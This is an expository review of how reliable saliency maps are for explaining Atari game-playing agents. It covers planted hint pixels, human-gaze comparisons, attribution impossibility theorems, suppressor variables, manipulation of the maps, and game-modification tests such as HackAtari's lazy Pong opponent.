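The comparison is also partly circular, because Huber and colleagues tuned the methods to the benchmark by testing 4,918 combinations of settings on ten states and choosing among them by insertion area. The areas also vary widely between states, with a standard deviation of 9.6 around LIME's 7.48 in Breakout. A practitioner can still use the test to reject a map that does no better than a random one under a cover that makes sense for the game. A high area is evidence that the map highlights pixels that matter when the rest of the screen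 is hidden in that way.

### Planting a known cause

The checks so far have no known correct answer to compare the map with. Greydanus and colleagues supplied one by adding "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Their brightness indicated which move an expert agent was most likely to make. The researchers trained one set of agents to predict the expert's moves from these screens, and a control set on screens where the hint pixels had random values. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two sets apart by watching them play.

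In all three games, the saliency maps differed clearly between the two sets of agents, and those for the first set highlighted the hint pixels. This is a strong result because the control agents' screens had hint pixels too, so a method that merely highlighted bright spots would have highlighted them for both sets. A method that passes this kind of check can detect the kind of dependence that was planted. Failing it would be stronger evidence against the method than a poor insertion curve, because the researcher knows what the agent relies on.

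Greydanus and colleagues then showed videos of two Breakout agents to 31 students, first without maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number who chose the sounder agent rose from 11 to 18. With maps, 67.7 per cent also identified the hint pixels as the main information used by the agent that relied on them. The maps probably helped, since the students mentioned the highlighted dots in their comments. But everyone saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice without maps, so some of the improvement could have come from watching a second time.

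Saliency maps that reveal planted hint pixels may not reveal faults that nobody planted. The hints are small and isolated, so a blur nearly erases them without touching another object. They always appear in the same place, and they contain the whole answer. The opponent's paddle in Pong is a harder case, because a sound player might well look at it too. The students also only had to notice that an agent was using something that didn't belong in the game.

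A harder version could use faint hints, place them on the ball, or pair them with a second cue that indicates the same move. It could also use an absence as a hint, such as a missing brick that indicates the right move. A method that found all of these would deserve more trust on an ordinary agent, although the researcher would still be extrapolating from planted causes to unknown ones.

### Comparing maps with human gaze

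A map can also be compared with where people look. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared blur maps of agents in six Atari games with the gaze of expert players. The players played almost frame by frame, which gave them time to look at what they needed. The agents reached situations that the players had not, so Guo and colleagues trained a network to predict human gaze and compared the agents' maps with its predictions.

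The average correlation was 0.170 for untrained agents and 0.320 for trained ones. During training, this average also correlated with the agents' scores at 0.813, but some correlation is expected because both tend to rise as training goes on. More than half of the final similarity was present before the agents had learned anything, presumably because people and untrained networks both respond to conspicuous objects.

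A map that resembles human gaze is not necessarily faithful. An agent may play well by using something that people ignore, and a faithful map should then differ from human gaze. Guo and colleagues probably saw this when they trained Breakout agents to weight distant rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones. The agents' maps concentrated on the number of lives left, which people rarely look at.

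The gaze data are also an incomplete record of human attention because, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, a player can keep the number of lives in mind without looking at it. They therefore added a measure that mainly penalises an agent for missing what people look at, not for highlighting something else. This is fairer to the agent, but using it still means assuming that whatever matters to a person should matter to the network. Gaze comparisons are better for finding differences worth investigating than for deciding whether a map is right.

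### A console with known wiring

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, took a different approach to the lack of a known correct attribution. They rebuilt the Atari console as a differentiable program, so that researchers can compute attributions for a complex machine whose workings are completely known. In tests on all 64 supported games, their two versions both matched the reference emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel.

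A console works in discrete steps, which normally have no useful derivative. The new versions therefore run the exact program forwards and use smooth approximations only to compute derivatives backwards. An attribution then refers to a real game frame, though its values depend on the approximation.

Maier and colleagues show in Space Invaders that a gradient can miss an obvious cause. Pushing the joystick to the right moves the player's cannon, but the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is exactly zero because the cannon's position is a whole number of columns. When they let the position vary smoothly between columns, the whole gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. Working backwards from a rightward movement of the cannon gave +35.7 for "right", −35.7 for "left" and zero for "up" and "down", which matches the wiring.

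The known mechanism here is the console's, not a trained policy's. It covers the steps from joystick to game state and from game state to pixels, while a saliency map of an agent concerns the step from pixels to action. A method that correctly traces the cannon to the joystick might still fail on a network with millions of learned weights. Maier and colleagues say they have neither ranked attribution methods nor studied a learned agent, and leave both to later work. Someone who connects a policy to the console could follow a derivative from the logit for "up" through the pixels to the byte that stores the ball's height, then change that byte and see whether the agent responds as the derivative predicts.

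## Why a correctly computed map can mislead

Some conclusions do not follow from a saliency map even when every score is computed correctly. Several papers prove this for particular methods and questions, but because of their assumptions, some of the results do not cover what people usually want to know about a game-playing agent.

### The score and the effect of a small change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines the use of a pixel's score to predict how the output would respond to a small change in that pixel. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for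 each pixel, each pixel gets the score that its own function would give it alone.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the baseline is black. We want to know what happens if the brightness changes by up to 0.1. If the output depends only on this pixel, completeness fixes the pixel's score as the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. Here are four networks, each of which follows a straight line between brightness 0 and 0.7:

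| Effect of brightening the pixel slightly | Output between 0.7 and 0.9 | Output at 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output rises | $x$ | 0.8 | 0 |
| Output falls | $1.6 - x$ | 0.8 | 0 |
| No effect | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Output rises | $x$ | −0.2 | 1 |

The pixel gets the same score in the first three networks, although they respond differently to a small change, and a different score in the last network, although it responds exactly as the first does.

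The proof works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues fix any behaviour near the pixel's current value, then choose the slope further away so that the output at the baseline produces whatever score they want. Linearity lets them add other pixels without changing this pixel's score. The baseline must lie outside the range of changes in question, and the class of networks must be rich enough to contain such piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of moderate size are.

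They state the consequence in terms of a test that looks only at the scores and decides whether the output rises or falls. Let the specificity be the test's lowest chance of being right on any network whose output rises, and the sensitivity its lowest chance on any network whose output falls. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss already achieves a sum of 1, with one half for each.

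This is a worst-case result, so a test could still work for most of the networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, they show that for the functions $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve, suitable baselines give a score with the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. For example, with $n = 2$, $a = 1$ and baseline values that average 0 and have a mean square of 0.6, the score is −0.6 although the slope is +1.

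They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10 per cent of their range. In almost every case, integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing at predicting the direction of the effect and at detecting whether the effect was substantial. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

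The image results are weaker evidence against saliency maps than they seem, because the test made slight changes to single pixels. Such a change is much smaller than a ball disappearing, and people read maps by looking at bright patches rather than at single pixels. The test also put SHAP at a disadvantage, because the software computed SHAP for images by hiding groups of pixels.

### Questions that escape the theorem

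The theorem does not apply to linear networks, where all these methods recover the effect of a change, or to the plain gradient, which by definition predicts the effect of a small enough change. It also excludes changes that reach the baseline. In the table, the score correctly gives the effect of turning the pixel black, which is closer to what someone wants to know when they ask what would happen without the ball. But when pixels interact, the score can get even this effect wrong, as it did for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$.

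Running the network on the altered input avoids the problem because it measures the output for that exact input, whereas a score reduces the network's behaviour between the frame and the baseline to one number.

If the question is whether any change within a range matters, Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying $n$ random ones. They assume a limit $L$ on how steeply the output can change, so that a large effect at one value must extend to its neighbours. For a range of width $\delta$ and an effect of size $\varepsilon$, their test never raises a false alarm and detects the effect with probability

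$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give a probability of about 92 per cent for one pixel. Testing ten pixels that may change together takes an estimated 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Direct testing therefore takes few enough runs to be practical for a specific hypothesis, but searching every combination of pixels this way is impractical.

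*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) addresses a similar but narrower question. Its measure, soft stability, is how often a prediction stays the same when more features are added to those the explanation selected. An older measure, hard stability, requires the prediction to stay the same for every small addition.

Later work has extended the negative result and looked for ways around it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves a similar theorem for counterfactual explanations, which give an altered input that would change the decision. Without a further guarantee that nearby inputs produce similar outputs, we learn nothing from such an example about other inputs, because a continuous function can match the known values and still take any value at another input. So if a Pong agent goes down when the ball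 is moved to one height, that alone does not establish what the agent would do if the ball were slightly higher.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) interprets the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a consequence of very general assumptions, which suggests that the scores might be more informative under narrower assumptions. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) tries narrower assumptions for integrated gradients. It assumes that the gradient never changes abruptly and that there is an ideal baseline, which is the same image with only the relevant feature missing. Under these assumptions, the closer a baseline is to the ideal, the smaller the upper bound on the error in its map. This supports studying the ball in Pong with a baseline frame that lacks only the ball, instead of a black screen. But the gradient of a ReLU network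 does change abruptly, and even the map from the ideal baseline may not predict the effect of a small change to the input.

### A pixel that matters to the network but not to the game

A pixel can affect the output without carrying any information about what the network is trying to detect. Suppose a game's screen flickers, and one pixel is brighter when a door is open. Let $z$ be 1 for an open door and −1 for a closed one, and let $\eta$ be the flicker. The door's pixel is $x_1 = z + \eta$, and a pixel of empty background is $x_2 = \eta$. A network can recover the state of the door perfectly by subtracting:

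$$x_1 - x_2 = z + \eta - \eta = z$$

The background pixel is called a suppressor variable because it helps the network suppress the noise. It is useless alone, but the network does much worse without it because a closed door with a flicker of 2 gives $x_1 = 1$, the same as an open door with no flicker.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out how popular methods treat such a variable in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. They used a more general version of this example, which goes back to Haufe and colleagues, where the noise in the two inputs is only partly shared. With a noise correlation of $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best classifier's weights have the ratio

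$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

For $c = 0.8$ and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is about −1.01, so the uninformative input gets slightly more weight than the informative one. Other settings give it more than twice the weight of the informative input. Keeping only the highest scores therefore does not remove suppressors from a map.

Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all give the suppressor a nonzero score. So do tests that remove pixels and measure how much performance drops. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), also found that many methods did poorly on larger linear problems of this kind.

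Wilming and colleagues define an important feature as one statistically associated with the target, here the state of the door, so they regard these scores as errors. But the scores are right for someone who wants to know what the network uses, because changing $x_2$ changes the output. A map without $x_2$ would omit part of the computation.

Some methods do give the suppressor zero. One, from Haufe and colleagues, scores each input by its covariance with the output, meaning how far the two vary together across many frames. But this method has the opposite weakness, as we can see by comparing it with the gradient in a Pong network that uses only the opponent's paddle:

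| Pixels | Gradient | Covariance with the output |
|---|---|---|
| Background, in the network that subtracts the flicker | Not zero | Zero |
| Ball, in a network that uses only the opponent's paddle | Zero | Usually not zero |

The gradient correctly shows which pixels each network uses. The covariance shows which pixels vary with the network's output, and the ball's pixels vary with it because the paddle follows the ball.

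Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extended the covariance approach to nonlinear networks in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation around one input and converts its weights into a description of how the inputs vary with the output. On a benchmark with known answers, it gave fewer high scores to suppressors than the other methods did. This helps someone studying the door but not someone debugging the network, who needs to know that the network will fail if the background stops flickering with the rest of the screen.

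*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that manipulating a suppressor can change a model's output without affecting the target in the real world. In the example, darkening the background pixel raises the network's estimate that the door is open, but the door stays closed. A high score for that pixel is therefore no reason to think that the background matters in the game.

The analysis covers a linear model with two inputs. Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be completely uninformative. An agent also has no labelled target, so a researcher must decide whether "important" means associated with the door, with the best move or with the final score.

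### Storing the pixels differently

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) turned the dependence of gradient times input on how the software stores black into a general test. They added the same image $m$ to every input and corrected the constant term $b$ of each unit in the first layer:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b - w^\top m$$

The two terms cancel, so the new network gives the same output for the shifted image as the old one did for the original. All the other weights are the same, and so are the gradients.

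Suppose a network computes $2x$ for one pixel, with black stored as 0 and white as 1. Gradient times input gives black a score of 0 and white a score of 2. If the software instead stores black as −1 and white as 0, the equivalent network computes $2x + 2$ and the scores become −2 and 0, so the map highlights black pixels instead of white ones.

On handwritten digits, plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed the test, while gradient times input and LRP failed. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was the darkest value in the data, which shifts with the images, but failed with a baseline of zeros. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it averaged. Kindermans and colleagues then chose $m$ so that a hand-drawn cat appeared in the map of a digit, and integrated gradients failed even with the darkest-value baseline.

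In these failures, however, the baseline did not shift with the data. If a researcher also adds $m$ to the baseline, every image on the path shifts by $m$ and the integrated gradients stay the same. The cat appears because an all-black baseline in the new format corresponds to a different image in the old one. The failure therefore comes from the choice of baseline, not from any irregularity in the network, whose gradients never changed.

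### Small changes to the image

Gradients can change abruptly between two nearly identical images. For example, consider a network that outputs the larger of two pixels, $\max(x_1, x_2)$. At $(1.00, 0.99)$ the output is 1.00 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $(0.99, 1.00)$ the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Both saliency maps are correct, but they highlight different pixels.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) found similar behaviour in image classifiers in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They searched for small changes to 512 photographs that would alter the map but not the predicted label. One change moved the highlight from a truck to a cloud above it. Even without a search, when they randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels, on average less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for gradients,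 integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

The low overlap exaggerates how different the maps would look. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random changes did not greatly change a map's overall shape, although small areas were sensitive. A viewer might still see a bright region around the same object. The evidence is stronger against claims about individual pixels and against applying one map to all similar images.

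They explain the effect by the curvature of the network's output. For a small change $\delta$ to the image $x$, the gradient changes by approximately

$$\nabla F(x+\delta) - \nabla F(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Many tiny changes to separate pixels can add up to a large change in the gradient, so images with more pixels tend to be more vulnerable. Maps of small photographs were indeed more robust in their experiments. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the saliency method is doing its job, since it correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, and that the fragility belongs to the network.

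In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can choose almost the whole map. They minimised

$$\lVert h(x_{\text{new}}) - h_{\text{target}}\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert F(x_{\text{new}}) - F(x)\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the map and $\gamma$ sets how strictly the outputs must stay the same. Within a few thousand steps, barely visible changes gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. This worked for six methods, including guided backpropagation and LRP, and the network's outputs hardly changed.

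Dombrowski and colleagues also derived a limit on how much such manipulation can change a gradient map. The limit applies to networks that use softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU whose parameter $\beta$ controls how sharply it bends. If two images have the same output, their maps (scaled to length one) can differ by at most $\beta C$ times the distance between the images, measured along the surface of equal output, where $C$ depends on the network's weights. A lower $\beta$ lowers the limit, so they recommend replacing the ReLUs with softplus units while computing the map.

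In the two-pixel example, the maximum can be written as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Replacing the ReLU with softplus ($\beta = 1$) gives gradients of about $(0.502, 0.498)$ at the first image and $(0.498, 0.502)$ at the second, so the map no longer jumps. But the map now describes a different function, which outputs 1.69 instead of 1.00. For an agent, a researcher should at least check that the smoothed network chooses the same moves. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) instead changes the network itself by combining training on deliberately altered images with filters that smooth its internal feature maps. Its tests covered only convolutional classifiers and gradient-based maps.

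### Networks with the same behaviour and different maps

An attacker can also leave the images alone and change the network. Suppose a Pong agent's output equals the brightness of one pixel, $x_1$, where the ball may appear. Two wall pixels, $x_2$ and $x_3$, have the same brightness in every frame. The following network gives the same output throughout every game:

$$\tilde F(x) = x_1 + 1000\,(x_2 - x_3)$$

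Its gradient is $(1, 1000, -1000)$, so its map highlights the wall. Unlike adding a shared function to all the logits, this change preserves the behaviour only on frames that occur in the game. The map correctly shows that altering one wall pixel without the other would make the output jump, but the game never alters them separately.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a general version in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. They assume that the images that occur form a smooth $d$-dimensional surface in the $D$-dimensional space of pixel values. Training determines the network's output on this surface but not how the output changes in directions off it. For any network and any target map, there is another network with the same outputs on the surface whose gradient map, suitably scaled, differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most $d/D$. If Pong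 frames varied in ten independent ways, the bound for an input of 28,224 numbers would be about 0.0004.

Atari objects move in whole pixels, so the frames are separate points rather than a smooth surface. Correct outputs at separate points constrain the gradient even less than correct outputs across a smooth surface would. This only shows what is possible, and ordinary training may still produce networks whose outputs vary sensibly between frames.

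Anders and colleagues recommend keeping only the part of a map that lies along the surface. In the Pong example, the wall pixels always change together, so their gradients of 1000 and −1000 cancel and the map becomes $(1, 0, 0)$. The corrected map is better for explaining play on normal frames, but it does not show the network's extreme sensitivity to a damaged screen. Computing it also requires an estimate of how frames normally vary.

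In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained large image classifiers with an added loss term that favoured misleading maps. One network's Grad-CAM maps highlighted the border of the image regardless of its content. In another network, the LRP maps for "elephant" and "fire engine" were swapped in about 95 per cent of test images containing both, though the swap hardly worked on a third architecture. Accuracy usually fell by only about one or two percentage points, so the retrained networks behaved similarly, but not identically, to the originals.

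Grad-CAM had passed the weight-randomisation test and was still fooled, so passing that test doesn't protect a method against this kind of tampering. Removing pixels did expose the false maps. For one retrained network, Heo and colleagues removed pixels in the order given by the original network's map, and this did almost the same damage as it did to the original network. Removing the pixels that the false map ranked highest did less damage than removing random ones. The retrained network was apparently still using much the same parts of the image, even though its map had changed. SmoothGrad was harder to fool, since producing a convincing false map lowered the network's accuracy by about ten percentage points.

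Maps can also differ between networks that nobody has tampered with. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The networks were trained for the same task on the same data, but from different random starting weights. All performed well, yet their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The maps could still be correct, because the networks may have learned to use different parts of the recording.

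*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no single ranking of features can order every pair and be right about all such networks. Suppose two Pong agents play equally well, but one relies more on the ball and the other more on the opponent's paddle. Whichever feature a ranking puts first, it will be wrong about one of the agents. The ranking can avoid this by leaving the two features tied, but then it no longer orders every pair. The argument takes four lines, and the paper includes a computer-checked proof. The result doesn't rule out an accurate ranking for one particular agent, but it undermines using maps of a single trained network to make general claims about what Pong agents look at.

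## Testing an explanation by changing the game

People usually explain an agent's play in terms of objects, such as by saying that it aims at the tunnel or runs from the ghost. A saliency map scores pixels, so anyone who uses one to support such an explanation has to guess what the bright pixels represent in the network. Changing the object in the game and watching the agent can show whether the guess was right, but early users of saliency maps rarely did this.

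### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey and colleagues sorted the 46 claims in their survey by how each paper had used the map:

| Type of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Whole objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims are based on reading a bright region as something the agent is focusing on. Two of the three tested claims come from Annasamy and Sycara, whose maps suggested that their agents had memorised positions. In Ms. Pac-Man, they added a pellet beside a path that the agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its usual moves. In Space Invaders, they inverted the triangular arrangement of the enemies, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. The third claim,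 by Rupprecht and two co-authors, was that a Seaquest agent had not understood the need to surface for air. They let it play several unmodified games, and it mostly died of suffocation, which supports the claim.

Some claims are hard to test as written. One is that an agent playing Seaquest noticed a diver that it "misunderstood as an enemy". Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear how anyone could falsify a misunderstanding. It seems possible to make this claim testable. If the agent takes divers for enemies, replacing an enemy with a diver in the same position should not change its action. The claim is false if the agent fires at the enemy but not at the diver.

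### Writing a claim that can fail

Atrey and colleagues recommend putting every claim into the same form:

$$\{\text{objects } X\}\ \text{are salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\},\ \text{resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

A representation here is something the network computes from the pixels. For the tunnel in Breakout, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. Stating the claim this way separates what the map shows, which is that the bricks are salient, from two inferences about what the agent has learned and why it moves the paddle.

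The form still leaves out what result would count against the claim, so the researcher has to add a change to the game and a prediction of its effect. For example, Greydanus and colleagues inferred from their map that the Pong agent was carrying out a precise series of moves. If so, moving the ball after the series has begun should not change where the paddle goes, whereas an agent that follows the ball would move the paddle to the ball's new height. Such a test should probably use one change per game, because Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes work badly on agents with memory, such as this one.

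"Exploratory Not Explanatory" favours semantics-preserving changes, which alter the game but keep the concept being tested intact. Mirroring the whole Breakout screen, for example, changes every position but keeps the tunnel and the ball's distance from it. The paper predicts that if the agent has learned the concept, its saliency map will change in the same way as the screen.

For their own experiments, they used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the experimenter set the position of every object. They trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and Amidar, then computed gradient, blur and object maps of the altered games.

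### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

The first experiment began with a frame in which the map was bright around a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the brick wall and its tunnel sideways, expecting the bright region to follow. Instead, the map dimmed around the tunnel when they shifted the wall left and brightened there when they shifted it right. Since the paddle was on the right of the screen, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the pattern around the tunnel still changed. It also changed when they mirrored the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle.

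This is good evidence against the claim that the agent treats all tunnels alike, but weaker evidence against the claim that it aims at the tunnel it dug. The experiment assumes that a network which recognises a tunnel in one place will respond the same way to its mirror image, which isn't guaranteed. The convolutional layers apply the same filters across the whole screen, but the fully connected layer above them has separate weights for each position. An agent that always digs on one side isn't trained on tunnels on the other. In the saliency map for the critic of Greydanus and colleagues' agent, for instance, the upper left corner of the wall was highlighted.

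This experiment's outcome was also a saliency map, but the claim was about where the agent sends the ball. An agent might aim at a tunnel that is dim on the map or ignore one that is bright. To test whether the agent aims at tunnels, one could start many games from the same frame, changing only the tunnel's column, and count how often the ball reaches each column with and without a tunnel there.

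### Changing the displayed score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player walks along the passages of a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues thought the agent might use the score as a guide. The game is deterministic, so a given score tends to occur at the same point on a familiar route, and the network could have learned something like a lookup table from scores to moves.

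They altered the displayed score in four ways and averaged the results of 50 runs over the first 1,000 time steps. For each step, they compared the change in reward with the change in the saliency of the score. The table gives the correlations between the two:

| Change to the displayed score | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
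| Replaced by a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered by 1 to 20 at each step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four changes affected the reward, typically because the agent died early. Play suffered particularly when the score jumped around. But the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal pattern throughout.

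The paper's main text describes all but one of the object-map correlations as insignificant, but its appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Either way, the correlations are weak, and the largest, 0.274, accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variance. The p-values also overstate the evidence, because they are consistent with a sample of 1,000, one for each time step, and successive steps of a game are far from independent. The procedure could also create a positive correlation by itself. When an agent died early, the researchers set its saliency to zero and kept its reward at the last value, so both measures fell below normal together.

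I would draw a different lesson from this experiment than its authors do. They take it as a case where correlation was mistaken for causation. But changing nothing except the digits made the agent play worse, so the map was right to highlight them. The damage even gives some support to the lookup-table hypothesis, although unfamiliar digits might upset a network that doesn't use the score as a guide. (No normal game starts with a score of 3,000.)

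The attempt to infer the score's role from its brightness failed because a saliency map shows how strongly an object affects the network's output, but not whether that effect helps. If the network chooses its moves by looking up the score, covering the digits removes information it needs, whether the displayed number is right or wrong. The digits would therefore be bright in both cases, even though the agent would play well with the right score and badly with the wrong one.

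### The distance of enemies in Amidar

The third experiment started from an impression that enemies looked brighter in the saliency maps when they were close to the player. The hypothesis was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and correlated each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. If the impression was right, the correlations should be negative.

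With object maps, only one of the five enemies had a clear negative correlation, at −0.275, and another had a positive one of 0.119. The paper also lists −0.298 for a third enemy, but that figure is probably a misprint, because the p-value beside it, 0.35, would fit a correlation of about −0.03. The researchers then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away. The resulting correlations ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and none differed significantly from zero.

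The blur maps fit the impression better than the paper suggests. In ordinary play, all five correlations between an enemy's distance and its brightness were negative, ranging from −0.19 to −0.32. After the researchers moved the enemies, only one clear negative correlation remained, at −0.126. Perhaps nearby enemies are brighter in ordinary play because of something else related to distance, such as where on the board the player meets them. The p-values imply that most of the moved enemies had little more than 100 measurements each, enough to detect a strong effect of distance but not a weak one.

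So the viewer's impression was at best a rough description of the maps, and an observational check alone cast doubt on it for one type of map. The experiment did not measure whether the agent turned away when an enemy came near, so it does not show whether the agent avoids enemies.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool that can suggest hypotheses but not establish them. This seems right to me, though their survey supports it better than their experiments do, because two of the three experiments only tested whether the map changed. Research on Pong has tested whether the agent can still play, which is more useful to know.

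### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But the saliency map showed little besides the agent's own paddle, so they concluded that the agent was not robust and had overfitted to this opponent. They did not test what that conclusion predicts, which is how the agent would play against a different opponent.

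In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Neuwirth and Riley tested agents against different opponents in their own version of Pong. After about 6,000 rounds of training against an opponent that always tracks the ball, the agents frequently won. When the same agents faced a human, or an opponent that tracked the ball only while it was approaching, they did no better than random moves. This fits the prediction of overfitting, but it could mean either that the agents depended on the opponent's paddle or that they had memorised a series of moves. An agent trained with a ball 6 pixels across instead of 2 could compete against a human, which suggests that agents rely on the paddle partly because the ball is hard to see.

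Delfosse and colleagues discovered this shortcut without a saliency map. They trained agents that work from a list of objects and converted the resulting policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. In one Pong position, the tree chose its move based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This led the researchers to notice how closely the opponent follows the ball. They suggest that the paddle is a more reliable signal for agents because the ball flickers on the screen.

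The next experiments used networks that play from pixels. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21. One set of these networks averaged 16.4, compared with 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random moves. With the opponent hidden, their average score fell to about the level of random moves, although their saliency maps had highlighted the ball as well as the paddles.

The version with a visible but "lazy" opponent is a better test, because each object looks the same as usual. *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced a tool for modifying Atari games, explains that Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, and that altering one of them changes how the opponent behaves. The lazy opponent stands still after hitting the ball and moves again once the agent has returned it. Blüml and colleagues report the scores of six agents:

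| Agent | Normal opponent | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

C51, i-DQN and MDQN are variants of DQN. PPO and IMPALA are actor-critic methods.

The lazy opponent should be no harder to beat, because it stands still for half of every rally. The test is designed to pair a high ball with a low opponent, which rarely happens in normal play. Five of the six agents evidently depended on the usual link between the opponent's movements and the ball's.

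IMPALA lost only three points, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable, and a finding about one Pong agent may not hold for another. Blüml and colleagues suggest that several features of IMPALA's training might explain its robustness, but they leave the question to later work.

Training can also remove the shortcut. Delfosse and colleagues gave their object-based agents an extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball, and these agents learned to play well without relying on the opponent.

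These experiments don't show how a network combines the two cues when both are present. A test on single decisions could place the ball high and the opponent's paddle low in all four stacked images, and record which one the agent follows. Repeating this with the positions reversed would show whether the agent uses only the opponent's paddle, or uses both cues but usually follows the paddle.

### Simplified versions of other games

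Blüml and colleagues ran similar tests on 17 Atari games. They focused on changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder, because a lower score on a harder game could just reflect the difficulty. To check that the changes didn't make the games harder, they had about 130 people play 15 of them. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original followed by a modified version, for 15 minutes each. People did better on the modified versions of 13 games and worse on those of Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man.

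The networks mostly did worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of them on average, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games. Here are some of the scores before and after a change:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the player becomes red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball become red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all the bricks become red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
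| Space Invaders: the shields move by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: the dangers disappear | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

Huber and colleagues hypothesised that the best strategy in Space Invaders may not need the protective shields, because the shields stayed dark in their saliency maps. The DQN in this table lost almost nine tenths of its score when the shields moved by three pixels. It is a different agent, so the result does not refute their hypothesis, but it shows that a network's play can depend heavily on an object even if a good strategy would not need it.

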